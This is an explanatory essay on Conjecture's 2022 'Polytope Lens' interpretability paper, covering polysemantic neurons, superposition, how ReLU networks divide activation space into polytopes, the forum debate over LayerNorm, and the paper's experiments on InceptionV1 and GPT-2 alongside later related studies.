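# Conjecture's 2022 Interpretability Research and the Polytope Lens

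## Why Conjecture doubted that neurons and directions are the basic units

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of weights, and nobody records what those weights end up doing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah compared the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, and the numbers that flow through the network as it runs correspond to the contents of memory. Anyone reverse-engineering a program has to divide that memory into variables, since a line such as y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for. Olah argued that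 an investigator must likewise first split a network's internal state into pieces that can be understood separately.

Conjecture, a London company, took up that question in 2022. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It started that March with the founders and five early employees, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). Most of them came from EleutherAI, a research collective that had trained large language models. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) said it would be a for-profit company and that its interpretability research would focus less on tracing small circuits and more on insights that carry over to models with many billions of parameters.

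The company's main interpretability posts of 2022, with the dates that Conjecture gives on its website, were these:

- 14 July: *Circumventing interpretability*, a conceptual essay on whether interpretability would hold up against a capable AI.
- 23 September: *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, the team's main research paper, which also appeared as a preprint in November.
- 16 November: *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, a survey of discussions among researchers at several organisations.
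- 28 November: *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*, a search for meaningful directions in the weights of language models.
- 1 December: *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, on a rescaling step inside language models.
- 13 December: *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report on recovering directions that overlap.

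In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (September 2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues asked how to divide a neural network into its natural parts, and they doubted both of the usual answers, the neuron and the direction.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a fixed number (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function. The most common function in this literature is ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output, its activation, is then

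a = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the list of weights and b the bias. If the total before ReLU is negative, the neuron is off.

A layer consists of many such neurons side by side. Their activations for a given input form a vector, and activation space is the space of all vectors the layer could produce, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another. A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis. The opening claim of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that they correspond to directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog nose" or "comma in a list".

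### Why single neurons disappoint

Single neurons were the obvious units to study first. For about a century, most neuroscientists worked from the "neuron doctrine", which held that you understand a nervous system by learning what its individual cells respond to. This approach led them to cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches, and cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. Researchers found similar neurons in artificial networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have long studied, Olah and colleagues described neurons that activate for curves of one particular orientation.

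Theory gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. In a purely linear network, rotating a layer's activation space and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave the output unchanged, so no axis would be special. ReLU breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the resulting axes a privileged basis. They expect it to encourage features to line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

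Researchers usually check what a neuron responds to by running many images or texts through the network and looking at the ones that activate it most. For one neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found a mix of dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats. A neuron in GPT2-Medium, a language model from OpenAI, activated strongly for commas in lists, diminutive adjectives (they list "small", "lame" and "tired") and prepositions such as "of", "in" and "by". Researchers call neurons like these polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to only one feature monosemantic.

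Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property shared by the cat faces, cat legs and fronts of cars that activate one InceptionV1 neuron, but found none. When they generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Such neurons also make the weights between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can read them off one at a time.

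Polysemantic neurons are common. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that respond to a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats polysemantic neurons as a main reason to look for another unit.

### Features as directions, and superposition

A feature with no neuron of its own may be spread over several. Statistical methods that reduce many dimensions to a few often do recover combinations of neurons that encode one feature each, and this is much of the case for directions. Elhage and colleagues state the idea exactly. Each feature has a direction of its own, W₁ for the first, W₂ for the second and so on, and the layer's activation vector is the sum

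x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where x₁ is the strength with which the first feature is present. The direction carries the meaning and the length carries the amount. The best-known illustration comes from the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". It is also a convenient format for the network, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, just by having weights that match it.

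An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may benefit from representing many more features than that. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. This overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, where the presence of one feature makes others seem faintly present as well.

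Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five through a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to represent the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

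A pentagon illustrates the role of the ReLU. Its five features are represented by directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small false positives. It also reduces the true reading to 0.69, but longer direction vectors can make up the difference. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their vectors partly cancel, and the largest reading, 0.62, belongs to feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features seldom occur together. In a purely linear model, which has no ReLU, it is never worthwhile because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, the interference always outweighs the benefit of the additional features.

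Black and colleagues use two polysemantic neurons to illustrate the same filtering deeper inside a network. Suppose neuron A activates for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron takes input from both, with a threshold that neither can reach alone. A cat's ear activates only A, so the car neuron stays off. A car wheel activates both A and B, which turns the car neuron on. Later neurons for cats, clocks or dumbbells also receive some input from the wheel, but as long as it stays below their thresholds, they output nothing and the interference doesn't spread.

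It was an open question in 2022 how far real networks work this way, and it still is. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* came out nine days before Conjecture's post, so the team was building on a mechanism that had only just been clearly demonstrated for the first time, in very small networks.

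### Two complaints against directions

Black and colleagues conclude that if superposition occurs, some feature directions will necessarily be polysemantic, which is the problem directions were meant to solve. With more features than dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so activity along one also shows up along those it overlaps with. For example, activity along the "dog nose" direction may come from a dog nose or from several other features whose directions each overlap slightly with it.

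*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* directs this criticism at what it calls a naive version of the directions view. That qualification matters because Elhage and colleagues had already made interference, and its removal by ReLU, central to their account. A commenter on the forum version of the paper argued similarly that, as far as they understood, nobody who works with directions supposes that the network is linear. According to the commenter, the claim is that directions are meaningful after each nonlinear step, and that the network uses the nonlinear step to turn one set of meaningful directions into the next.

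That seems right as a description of the practice, but Black and colleagues have an answer to it. Even with a complete list of a layer's feature directions, each combination of active features produces its own pattern of interference, which affects which later neurons cross their thresholds. Finding out which ones do mostly requires running the computation. Black and colleagues think this defeats much of the purpose, which was to predict a network's behaviour without running it. They accept that the problem would shrink if interference were always negligible on the inputs a network actually receives. The disagreement therefore depends on how large interference is in real networks, which could be measured, but neither side had done so.

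The other objection is that scaling an activation vector can change what the later layers compute, when it should change only how strongly the vector's features are present. This objection would hold even if superposition were rare. In a fully linear network with no biases, multiplying a layer's activations by a positive number scales all the class scores by the same factor, so the top class stays the same. This can fail in a ReLU network. A later neuron with a negative bias may be off at the normal scale and turn on once its incoming signal is large enough to outweigh the bias, and other neurons may turn off in a similar way. The later layers then perform a different calculation, and their activations point in a new direction even though the direction of the scaled vector hasn't changed.

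Black and colleagues gave an image classifier a photograph of a cougar and scaled up the activations in a hidden layer without changing their direction. The classifier's answer changed from cougar to cheetah. If directions represent features and scaling changes only their intensity, the answer should have stayed cougar.

Black and colleagues agreed with the objection that the experiment was unfair because no ordinary photograph would have produced activations that large. They argued that directions must then keep their meanings only within some range of activations, a "distribution of validity", and that the directions view does not specify where the range ends. This has some practical importance, because a network's behaviour is hard to predict outside its normal range, and an investigator would like to know when it has left that range. They also cite a related limit found in a 2021 study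 of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which many directions that had looked meaningful everywhere turned out to be ones that might be meaningful only locally.

### What the team wanted, and what it conceded

Black and colleagues wanted a better unit to capture invariance by picking out parts of the network's activity that keep a single meaning under changes such as scaling. They also wanted it to come with a boundary between normal and abnormal activations, so that researchers could tell when a direction no longer had its usual meaning. They hoped the new descriptions would be about as long and complicated as the existing ones, which is hard to achieve with anything that tries to track every threshold.

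Conjecture still considered directions useful. It wrote that some directions clearly carry a meaning, and that the view as a whole is a substantial part of the explanation and perhaps needs only modification. The cougar example partly supports this view, because scaling the activation changed the category to cheetah, another big cat. The categories that scaled activations drift into are quite often, though not always, related to the original.

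Their best evidence for directions was older work on curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors out of simpler detectors for lines and edges. They then set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using only the principles they had worked out, and its neurons approximated the originals across a range of curve radii and orientations. Black and colleagues add that the network lost little performance when the handmade detectors replaced its own. Few results in the field show understanding so directly, but curve detectors are an easy case because they sit in an early layer of a vision model and each has a neuron to itself. The reconstruction therefore shows what an investigator can do once the right units are known, but is less informative about how to find them where features overlap.

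Barez and colleagues take a similar position in their survey four years later, concluding that linear directions are a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, since there are well-documented exceptions. In 2022, Black and colleagues looked for their modification in a branch of deep learning theory that describes a ReLU network by the regions, or polytopes, into which its neurons' thresholds divide activation space.

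## How a ReLU network divides activation space into polytopes

A ReLU neuron is on when w·x + b is positive and off when it is negative. The points where w·x + b is zero form the boundary between these two regions. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions. The weights set the boundary's orientation, and the bias shifts it away from the origin.

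A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons is enough to show what follows from this. Let the neurons be

h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

and let the network choose between two classes, with a score of h₁ for class A and 2h₂ for class B. The first neuron's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, and the second's is the sloping line x₁ + x₂ = 3. The lines cross, so they cut the plane into four regions. Within any one region it is settled which neurons are on, and the ReLUs drop out of the formulas:

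| Neurons on | Code | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 10 | x₁ | 0 |
| second only | 01 | 0 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 |
| both | 11 | x₁ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 |

Each row is an affine transformation, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Black and colleagues call the regions polytopes and the strings of ones and zeros spline codes. The regions are convex (a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it) because each neuron makes one straight cut. Some regions, including all four here, extend forever in some direction.

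### Deeper layers and the number of regions

Suppose a second layer contains the neuron h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 4). Its boundary depends on which earlier neurons are on. The boundary is x₁ = 4 where only the first is on, x₁ + x₂ = 7 where only the second is on, and 2x₁ + x₂ = 7 where both are on. These pieces join into a single line that bends at (4, −1) and (0, 7), where it meets the earlier neurons' boundaries. Where neither earlier neuron is on, the input to h₃'s ReLU is −4, so h₃ stays off. The three neurons therefore produce seven regions, and one of the eight possible codes never occurs.

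Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that this pattern is general. For almost any choice of weights, a later neuron's boundary is a single hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers create, and it can bend only where it meets an earlier boundary. The set of inputs that share a code is convex, however deep the network is.

The construction can also start from a hidden layer. A code that covers layers L to L+K identifies a region of layer L's input space and the path that an activation vector in that region takes through those layers. Black and colleagues plotted a flat slice through the 40,768-dimensional input space of a late layer of InceptionV1. This one slice passed through the activations for a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, and it contained a great many polytopes.

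Black and colleagues trace the geometric picture to Nair and Hinton, who noted in 2010 that each ReLU unit corresponds to a hyperplane and that N units can create 2^N regions, each with its own linear model. The true number is often much lower. Ten lines in general position cut a plane into 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, although ten neurons have 1,024 possible codes. Depth can raise the maximum exponentially, but Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights, under reasonable conditions on gradients and biases, the average number per unit of volume is at most

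(T × number of neurons)ⁿ / n!

where n is the number of input dimensions and T is a constant. This bound applies when there are at least as many neurons as dimensions, and it doesn't grow exponentially with depth. To create many more regions, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moved across the space. That takes very large or finely coordinated gradients, which random weights are unlikely to provide and training seems to have trouble producing.

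Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in two-dimensional slices through networks they trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with more than 10¹⁸ possible codes. But the exponent in the bound is n, the number of dimensions, so for a layer like the one in InceptionV1, with 40,768 dimensions, the bound still allows an astronomical number of regions. Nobody could list all the polytopes of such a layer, so Black and colleagues work with the polytopes' codes.

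### Max-affine splines

The mathematical framework behind the paper comes from spline theory, which approximates complicated functions by joining simple pieces. A max-affine spline has the form

z(x) = max over r = 1, …, R of (a_r·x + b_r)

With one input, this amounts to drawing R straight lines and always following the highest. The result has a kink wherever the highest line changes, so the lines alone determine the regions. A ReLU neuron is the case with two pieces. One has a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 0, the other has the neuron's weights and bias, and the neuron outputs whichever is larger.

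In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) showed that a large class of networks, including convolutional and residual ones, are chains of such splines when they use ReLU or similar functions. For a given input x, the whole network computes A(x)·x + B(x), where the matrix A(x) and the vector B(x) depend only on the region containing x. Balestriero and Baraniuk interpreted each row of A(x) as a template for one class, which the network compares with the input. In polytope 11 of the example, the template for class A is (1, 0) and the template for class B is (2, 2). They also proposed measuring the distance between two images based on the difference between their region codes, and Conjecture later did something similar.

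Srivastava, Masci and colleagues had already found some evidence that these codes carry meaning in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014). They trained a ReLU network on MNIST and recorded only which of the 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer were on for each test image. When they plotted the codes so that similar ones lay close together, ten clusters appeared, one for each digit. The same layer in an untrained network showed no such structure. They also classified each of the 10,000 test images by finding the images with the most similar codes, and made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

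The codes worked less well on harder data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, Srivastava and colleagues used a different type of network, whose codes record which unit in each small group has the highest activation. Classifying by codes gave an error rate of 43.6%, compared with 37.5% for the same method with full activations and 34.5% for the network itself. So a code preserves much of what a layer represents but leaves out some useful information in the activations.

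### What happens when an input is scaled

The two-neuron network offers a simple counterpart to the cougar experiment. Increasing t in the input (t, t) makes the vector longer without changing its direction. The first neuron outputs t. The second is off until t = 1.5 and then outputs 2t − 3. Score A is therefore always t, while score B is zero up to t = 1.5 and 4t − 6 after that. The code changes from 10 to 11 at t = 1.5, but B doesn't overtake A until t = 2.

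Scaling alone has changed the network's answer, as Black and colleagues said it could, but the change happens inside polytope 11, some way past the boundary. The scores never jump at a boundary, because a neuron that switches on there starts from zero. Crossing a boundary changes only how fast the scores grow afterward.

This qualifies the paper's statement that the polytope view and the directions view are identical within a polytope. Both views predict the same changes in the scores, since a step of a given length and direction adds the same amounts anywhere in polytope 11. But their predictions of which class scores highest can differ, because the −6 in score B stays fixed as the input grows.

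If the second neuron has no bias, score B becomes 4t and is the higher score at every positive scale. Both boundaries then pass through the origin, so the polytopes are wedges, and scaling a point by any positive amount keeps it in its wedge. Sharkey, joint first author of the paper with Black, made the same point in the forum discussion, saying that if all the boundaries meet at the origin, polytopes are essentially directions. In a ReLU network, the two accounts therefore differ under scaling because of the biases.

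### Features as groups of polytopes

Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar transformations. Two polytopes on either side of a boundary have codes that differ in one position, so their inputs take the same path through the network except at one neuron. From this, they infer that polytopes with similar codes apply similar transformations on average, as long as no neuron has unusually large weights. The number of positions in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, should then indicate how differently the network transforms two inputs. A network can transform two inputs similarly by sending them to nearby polytopes.

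A footnote in the paper suggests comparing two transformations by the Frobenius norm of the difference between their matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Between polytopes 10 and 11, the row for score B changes from (0, 0) to (2, 2), which gives √8, or about 2.8. Between 01 and 11, the row for score A changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which gives 1. The Hamming distance is 1 in both cases.

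If the weight from h₂ to score B is raised from 2 to 200, the boundaries and codes stay the same, but the difference between regions 10 and 11 rises to about 283. B now wins from about t = 1.504, just after the second neuron turns on.

The size of the change depends on how strongly the neuron responds to the input and how strongly it affects the output. Hamming distance doesn't account for either, and it can also count differences that have no effect. Hanin and Rolnick point out that if ReLUs switch off an entire layer, many regions with different codes apply the same transformation.

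When a forum commenter asked how to measure the similarity of neighbouring polytopes, Sharkey suggested the Frobenius norm and conceded that the difference "can be arbitrarily large" if the weights are unbounded. This is consistent with the paper's proviso about large weights, but it means that geometry alone cannot establish the central claim, which has to be a fact about trained networks. The claim may well be true of them, since trained weights are finite and the effects of individual neurons could average out over many boundaries, but Black and colleagues did not report the Frobenius norm for any real network. Counting each flipped neuron in proportion to its effect would deal with the example above but make the measure somewhat less simple.

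### LayerNorm and the case for directions

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom the paper thanks for feedback, raised two objections in the forum discussion. One of them concerned LayerNorm, a step in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Before a layer of the kind used in GPT-2 reads the vector, LayerNorm computes

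LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and γ and β are learned constants. Doubling x doubles both x − μ and σ, so the result stays the same.

Nanda argued that LayerNorm's rescaling does no harm if features are directions, but could push a vector into a different polytope if features are polytopes. The amount of rescaling also depends on every feature present at that moment, which makes it hard for the network to control. He therefore expected training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team hadn't thought much about LayerNorm. But he added that each layer is still nonlinear and that polytopes become relevant for whatever a perfectly linear model cannot explain.

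Nanda responded that the directions view never assumed a linear network, and gave an analysis of a network trained on modular addition as an example. Nanda also noted that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they help with interpretation. Hanin and Rolnick's counts support this, since they found about as many regions before training as after. Black and colleagues' best answer is still their argument about interference between features.

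A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* (July 2023), developed the LayerNorm objection further. GPT-2's MLP layers consist of ordinary neurons like those described so far, but LayerNorm projects every vector onto a sphere before it enters one of these layers. This reduces the polytopes to patches on the sphere. Vectors that point the same way land on the same spot, so lengthening a vector cannot move it from one patch to another.

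The post calls a direction monosemantic in the narrow sense that the layer applies the same affine transformation to every vector along it. Its author agreed in the comments that this holds only for the vector as a whole. Strengthening one feature among several changes the direction of the combined vector, which can move it into another patch. LayerNorm therefore resolves the objection about overall scale but not the one about combinations of features.

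In Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (December 2022), Eric Winsor called both directions and polytopes "unhelpful, or even harmful" for understanding normalization. Rescaling vectors to a fixed length preserves their directions but bends lines and planes, including polytope boundaries. Combined with affine steps, it can do useful computation. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and rescaling the result to length 1 changes that coordinate to 0.97, or to −0.97 if it started at −0.6. Applied to many points, these steps push most first coordinates towards 1 or −1, much as a network might reduce a temperature to "hot" or "cold". Shifting the points before rescaling can instead fold them, which separates extreme values from typical ones. Winsor built small networks whose only nonlinear step was normalization, and they could separate interlocking spirals and classify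 handwritten digits.

These experiments show what normalization can do, but not that language models depend on it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm step at a time, briefly training the model after each replacement so it could adjust. On a filtered set of varied text, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. Further training didn't close the gap, which suggests that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit. The largest model also failed badly on a few unusual sequences in the unfiltered text.

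The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. That wording fits the evidence better, because a model may use LayerNorm and still be trained to work without it. The result weakens the case that GPT-2 needs the kind of folding Winsor described. However, a model without LayerNorm also loses the protection against changes of scale, so the original objection to directions could apply to it again.

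### Smooth activations and attention

Most language models do not use ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve that behaves like ReLU for large positive and negative inputs but has no kink at zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extended the spline account to smooth functions by replacing each one or zero in the code with a probability. For one such function, the sigmoid-gated linear unit, a neuron with total input u has the code entry

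p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

and outputs p × u. At u = 1 the entry is 0.73, at u = 5 it is 0.99, and at u = 0 it is exactly one half. The transformation at any point is then a blend of the transformations on either side of the old boundary. Sharkey gave the same answer for GELU. The cost is that the transformation is no longer constant inside a region. It changes a little with every movement of the input, and the polytopes remain only as an approximation that works best far from the boundaries.

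Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, is a bigger problem. Each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can see, and the weights also depend on those tokens. The effect on one token's vector therefore varies continuously with the other tokens, so a list of which neurons are on or off can't describe it. Black and colleagues left open how to extend the polytope lens to attention.

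Researchers can still find a linear map for one input at a time. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden ran a sequence through a model and froze the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function at their values for that sequence. This leaves one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models as large as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

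Although the matrices were large, a few directions accounted for most of their effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these directions corresponded to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and others to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

An exact match at one input is a weak requirement, because many matrices map a given vector to a given output. Freezing the attention weights also does not explain why the model produced those weights. Golden found that these matrices fail even for nearby inputs and must be recomputed for every sequence, whereas a ReLU network applies the same matrix throughout a polytope.

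## Three predictions about polytopes and how they were tested

Black and colleagues tested three predictions about how polytopes relate to meaning in InceptionV1 and GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model. They predicted that a direction with several meanings overlaps several regions that each have one meaning, that polytope boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class, and that a direction loses its usual meaning where boundaries are dense. They concluded that their evidence supported the first two predictions but only partly supported the third.

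### Clusters with a single meaning

Trained networks mostly turn small changes in activations into small changes in output, so activations that lie close enough together should have similar meanings. To find groups of nearby activations, Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense patches and leaves isolated points ungrouped. In InceptionV1, they clustered the activations of all the channels at one fixed position in the image. In GPT2-small, they clustered the activations of all 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer, using 6 evenly spaced tokens from each 1,024-token sequence and skipping the first 100 tokens.

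Most of the clusters seemed to have one meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal. In GPT2-small, a cluster in the first layer contained the word "is" and its contraction, and one in a middle layer contained forward slashes in file paths. Later layers had clusters for DNA sequences and specific emotional states. The team judged this by looking at examples and did not report how many clusters seemed to have a single meaning.

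Clustering the spline codes by Hamming distance also produced meaningful groups. Clusters in early layers put "http" with "https", and clusters in later layers put together synonyms for the patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, because a code records only whether each neuron is on. But each entry also corresponds to an inequality that the activation vector must satisfy, and thousands of inequalities together confine the vector to a small region. The cluster labels were sometimes uncertain, as in "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

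In the forum discussion, Nanda said it was fairly intuitive that a model would place similar images, or words in similar contexts, close together. A more telling test would measure only each example's value along one polysemantic direction and check whether those values form clusters with one meaning each. Nanda would have found such clusters surprising and counted them as strong evidence for polytopes. The paper doesn't include this test, but the test is stricter than the prediction, which requires only that the regions overlap the direction. Dog noses and metal poles could occupy separate regions of activation space and still produce the same range of values on one neuron.

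The closest experiment in the paper used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector by adding positive amounts of a few fixed directions. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small, measured how closely each activation vector pointed along each direction, and coloured the vectors by their spline-code cluster. The vectors closest to a given direction largely shared one meaning, whereas on a strong version of the polytope view, a direction's meaning might change across polytope boundaries. The team found similar directions in InceptionV1.

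This result is in tension with the abstract's statement that directions "are not in general monosemantic", though the two are compatible because single neurons and arbitrary directions can still be polysemantic. But the prediction was about polysemantic directions, and most of the directions in this experiment turned out to be monosemantic. The experiment doesn't clearly favor directions either, because sixty-four is a small number for a layer of 3,072 neurons, and these directions may represent only the most prominent features. The plots also show only the vectors most similar to each direction, and Black and colleagues cite the BERT study's warning that top examples can make a unit look simpler than it is.

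Black and colleagues also reported no untrained-network control for the clusters, although they had compared trained and untrained networks when measuring boundary density. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed why such a control would help. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. These autoencoders are small networks that rebuild activations from a large set of directions, with few active at once. Another language model then described each direction and tried to predict from the description which tokens activated it. In many settings it did about as well for random models as for trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

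Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The clusters for slashes and "http" are therefore weak evidence, because even a random network receives the same input vector whenever the same token appears. The clusters of synonyms are harder to explain this way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) found a related problem when they randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

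### Boundaries between classes

Black and colleagues expected boundaries to gather between classes because networks need them there, both to silence interference and to separate classes that no straight cut can separate. For example, suppose that inputs of class A lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2 on a line, with class B between −0.5 and 0.5. No single threshold divides them. But the sum

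ReLU(x − 0.75) + ReLU(−x − 0.75)

is zero for every input in B and at least 0.25 for every input in A, so a later neuron can tell them apart with one threshold. Both boundaries, at 0.75 and −0.75, lie in the gaps between the classes.

To test this in InceptionV1, the team measured the density of boundaries between two activation vectors:

density = Hamming distance between their spline codes / distance between the vectors

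Dividing by the distance matters because images of different classes usually produce activations that are further apart, and a longer line tends to cross more boundaries. In the trained network, boundary density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but an untrained network did not show this pattern. The difference grew in later layers. The team expected this because two photographs of dogs may contain very different lines and curves, which early layers represent, but both contain fur, a dog's face and a tail.

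The tiny p-value does not mean that the effect is large. Black and colleagues call the difference small, and their chart's vertical axis starts at 80% to make it visible. Their test, Welch's t-test, divides the difference between two averages by its standard error,

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. With enough pairs, even a small difference produces a large t. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 940 pairs and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A difference of 6.8 points would then give t = 14.7. With 94 pairs in each group, the same difference would give about 4.7. The p-value also assumes that the pairs are independent, which would be doubtful if the same images appeared in many of them.

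Comparing the codes at the two endpoints can also miss crossings. One example is the straight line from (4.5, −3) to (−1, 9) in the three-neuron network from the previous section. The neuron h₃ is on at both ends, where it outputs 0.5 and 1, but off at the midpoint, where h₁ + h₂ is only 3.5. The line makes four crossings, two at h₃'s boundary and one at each of the other two, but the codes at its ends differ in only two positions. Longer lines have more room for double crossings, and lines between classes tend to be longer, so undercounting probably makes the reported difference too small.

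In an appendix, Black and colleagues measured density locally, which avoids this problem. They moved along an arc from one image's activations to another's, sampled 150 random points around each position, and counted the polytopes crossed per unit of distance. In layer inception3a, density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most, but they called the trend "relatively weak". Averages over 200 paths also rose around the midpoint in the lower layers, which the team interpreted as the path leaving the range of typical activations. In later layers, the density fell along the path and the curve flattened. This is hard to reconcile with a higher density of polytopes at the boundaries between classes, since the differences in the endpoint comparison were largest in these layers.

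### Larger regions in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for regions in which small changes to the vector that a transformer updates at each layer (its residual stream) hardly affect the output. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word, blended the two last-token vectors after the first layer in 50 steps, and ran the rest of the model on each blend. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output of the small model Qwen2-0.5B barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. Janiak and colleagues inferred that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and the other two in the same one.

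They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with model size and training, and were almost absent in models with random weights.

These regions are much larger than polytopes. Between two prompts, the output typically jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. These gates play a similar role to on/off neurons. The count is a lower bound on the number of sign changes along the path, because it compares only the endpoints. The result fits the proposal that a meaningful unit consists of many neighbouring polytopes. But it also means most individual boundaries have little effect on the output, so an investigator needs more than the codes to find where one unit ends and the next begins.

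It is less clear that stable regions follow meaning. Among the random pairs, the two texts in each of the pairs with the gentlest changes ended in the same token, however unrelated the rest was, while the pairs with the sharpest changes ended in different tokens. For example, the change was gentle between "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the". After only one layer, a token's vector may still reflect mostly the token itself, so these regions could correspond to words more than meanings. The mist and dust example suggests otherwise, but it was one of only three similar pairs that the researchers chose by hand.

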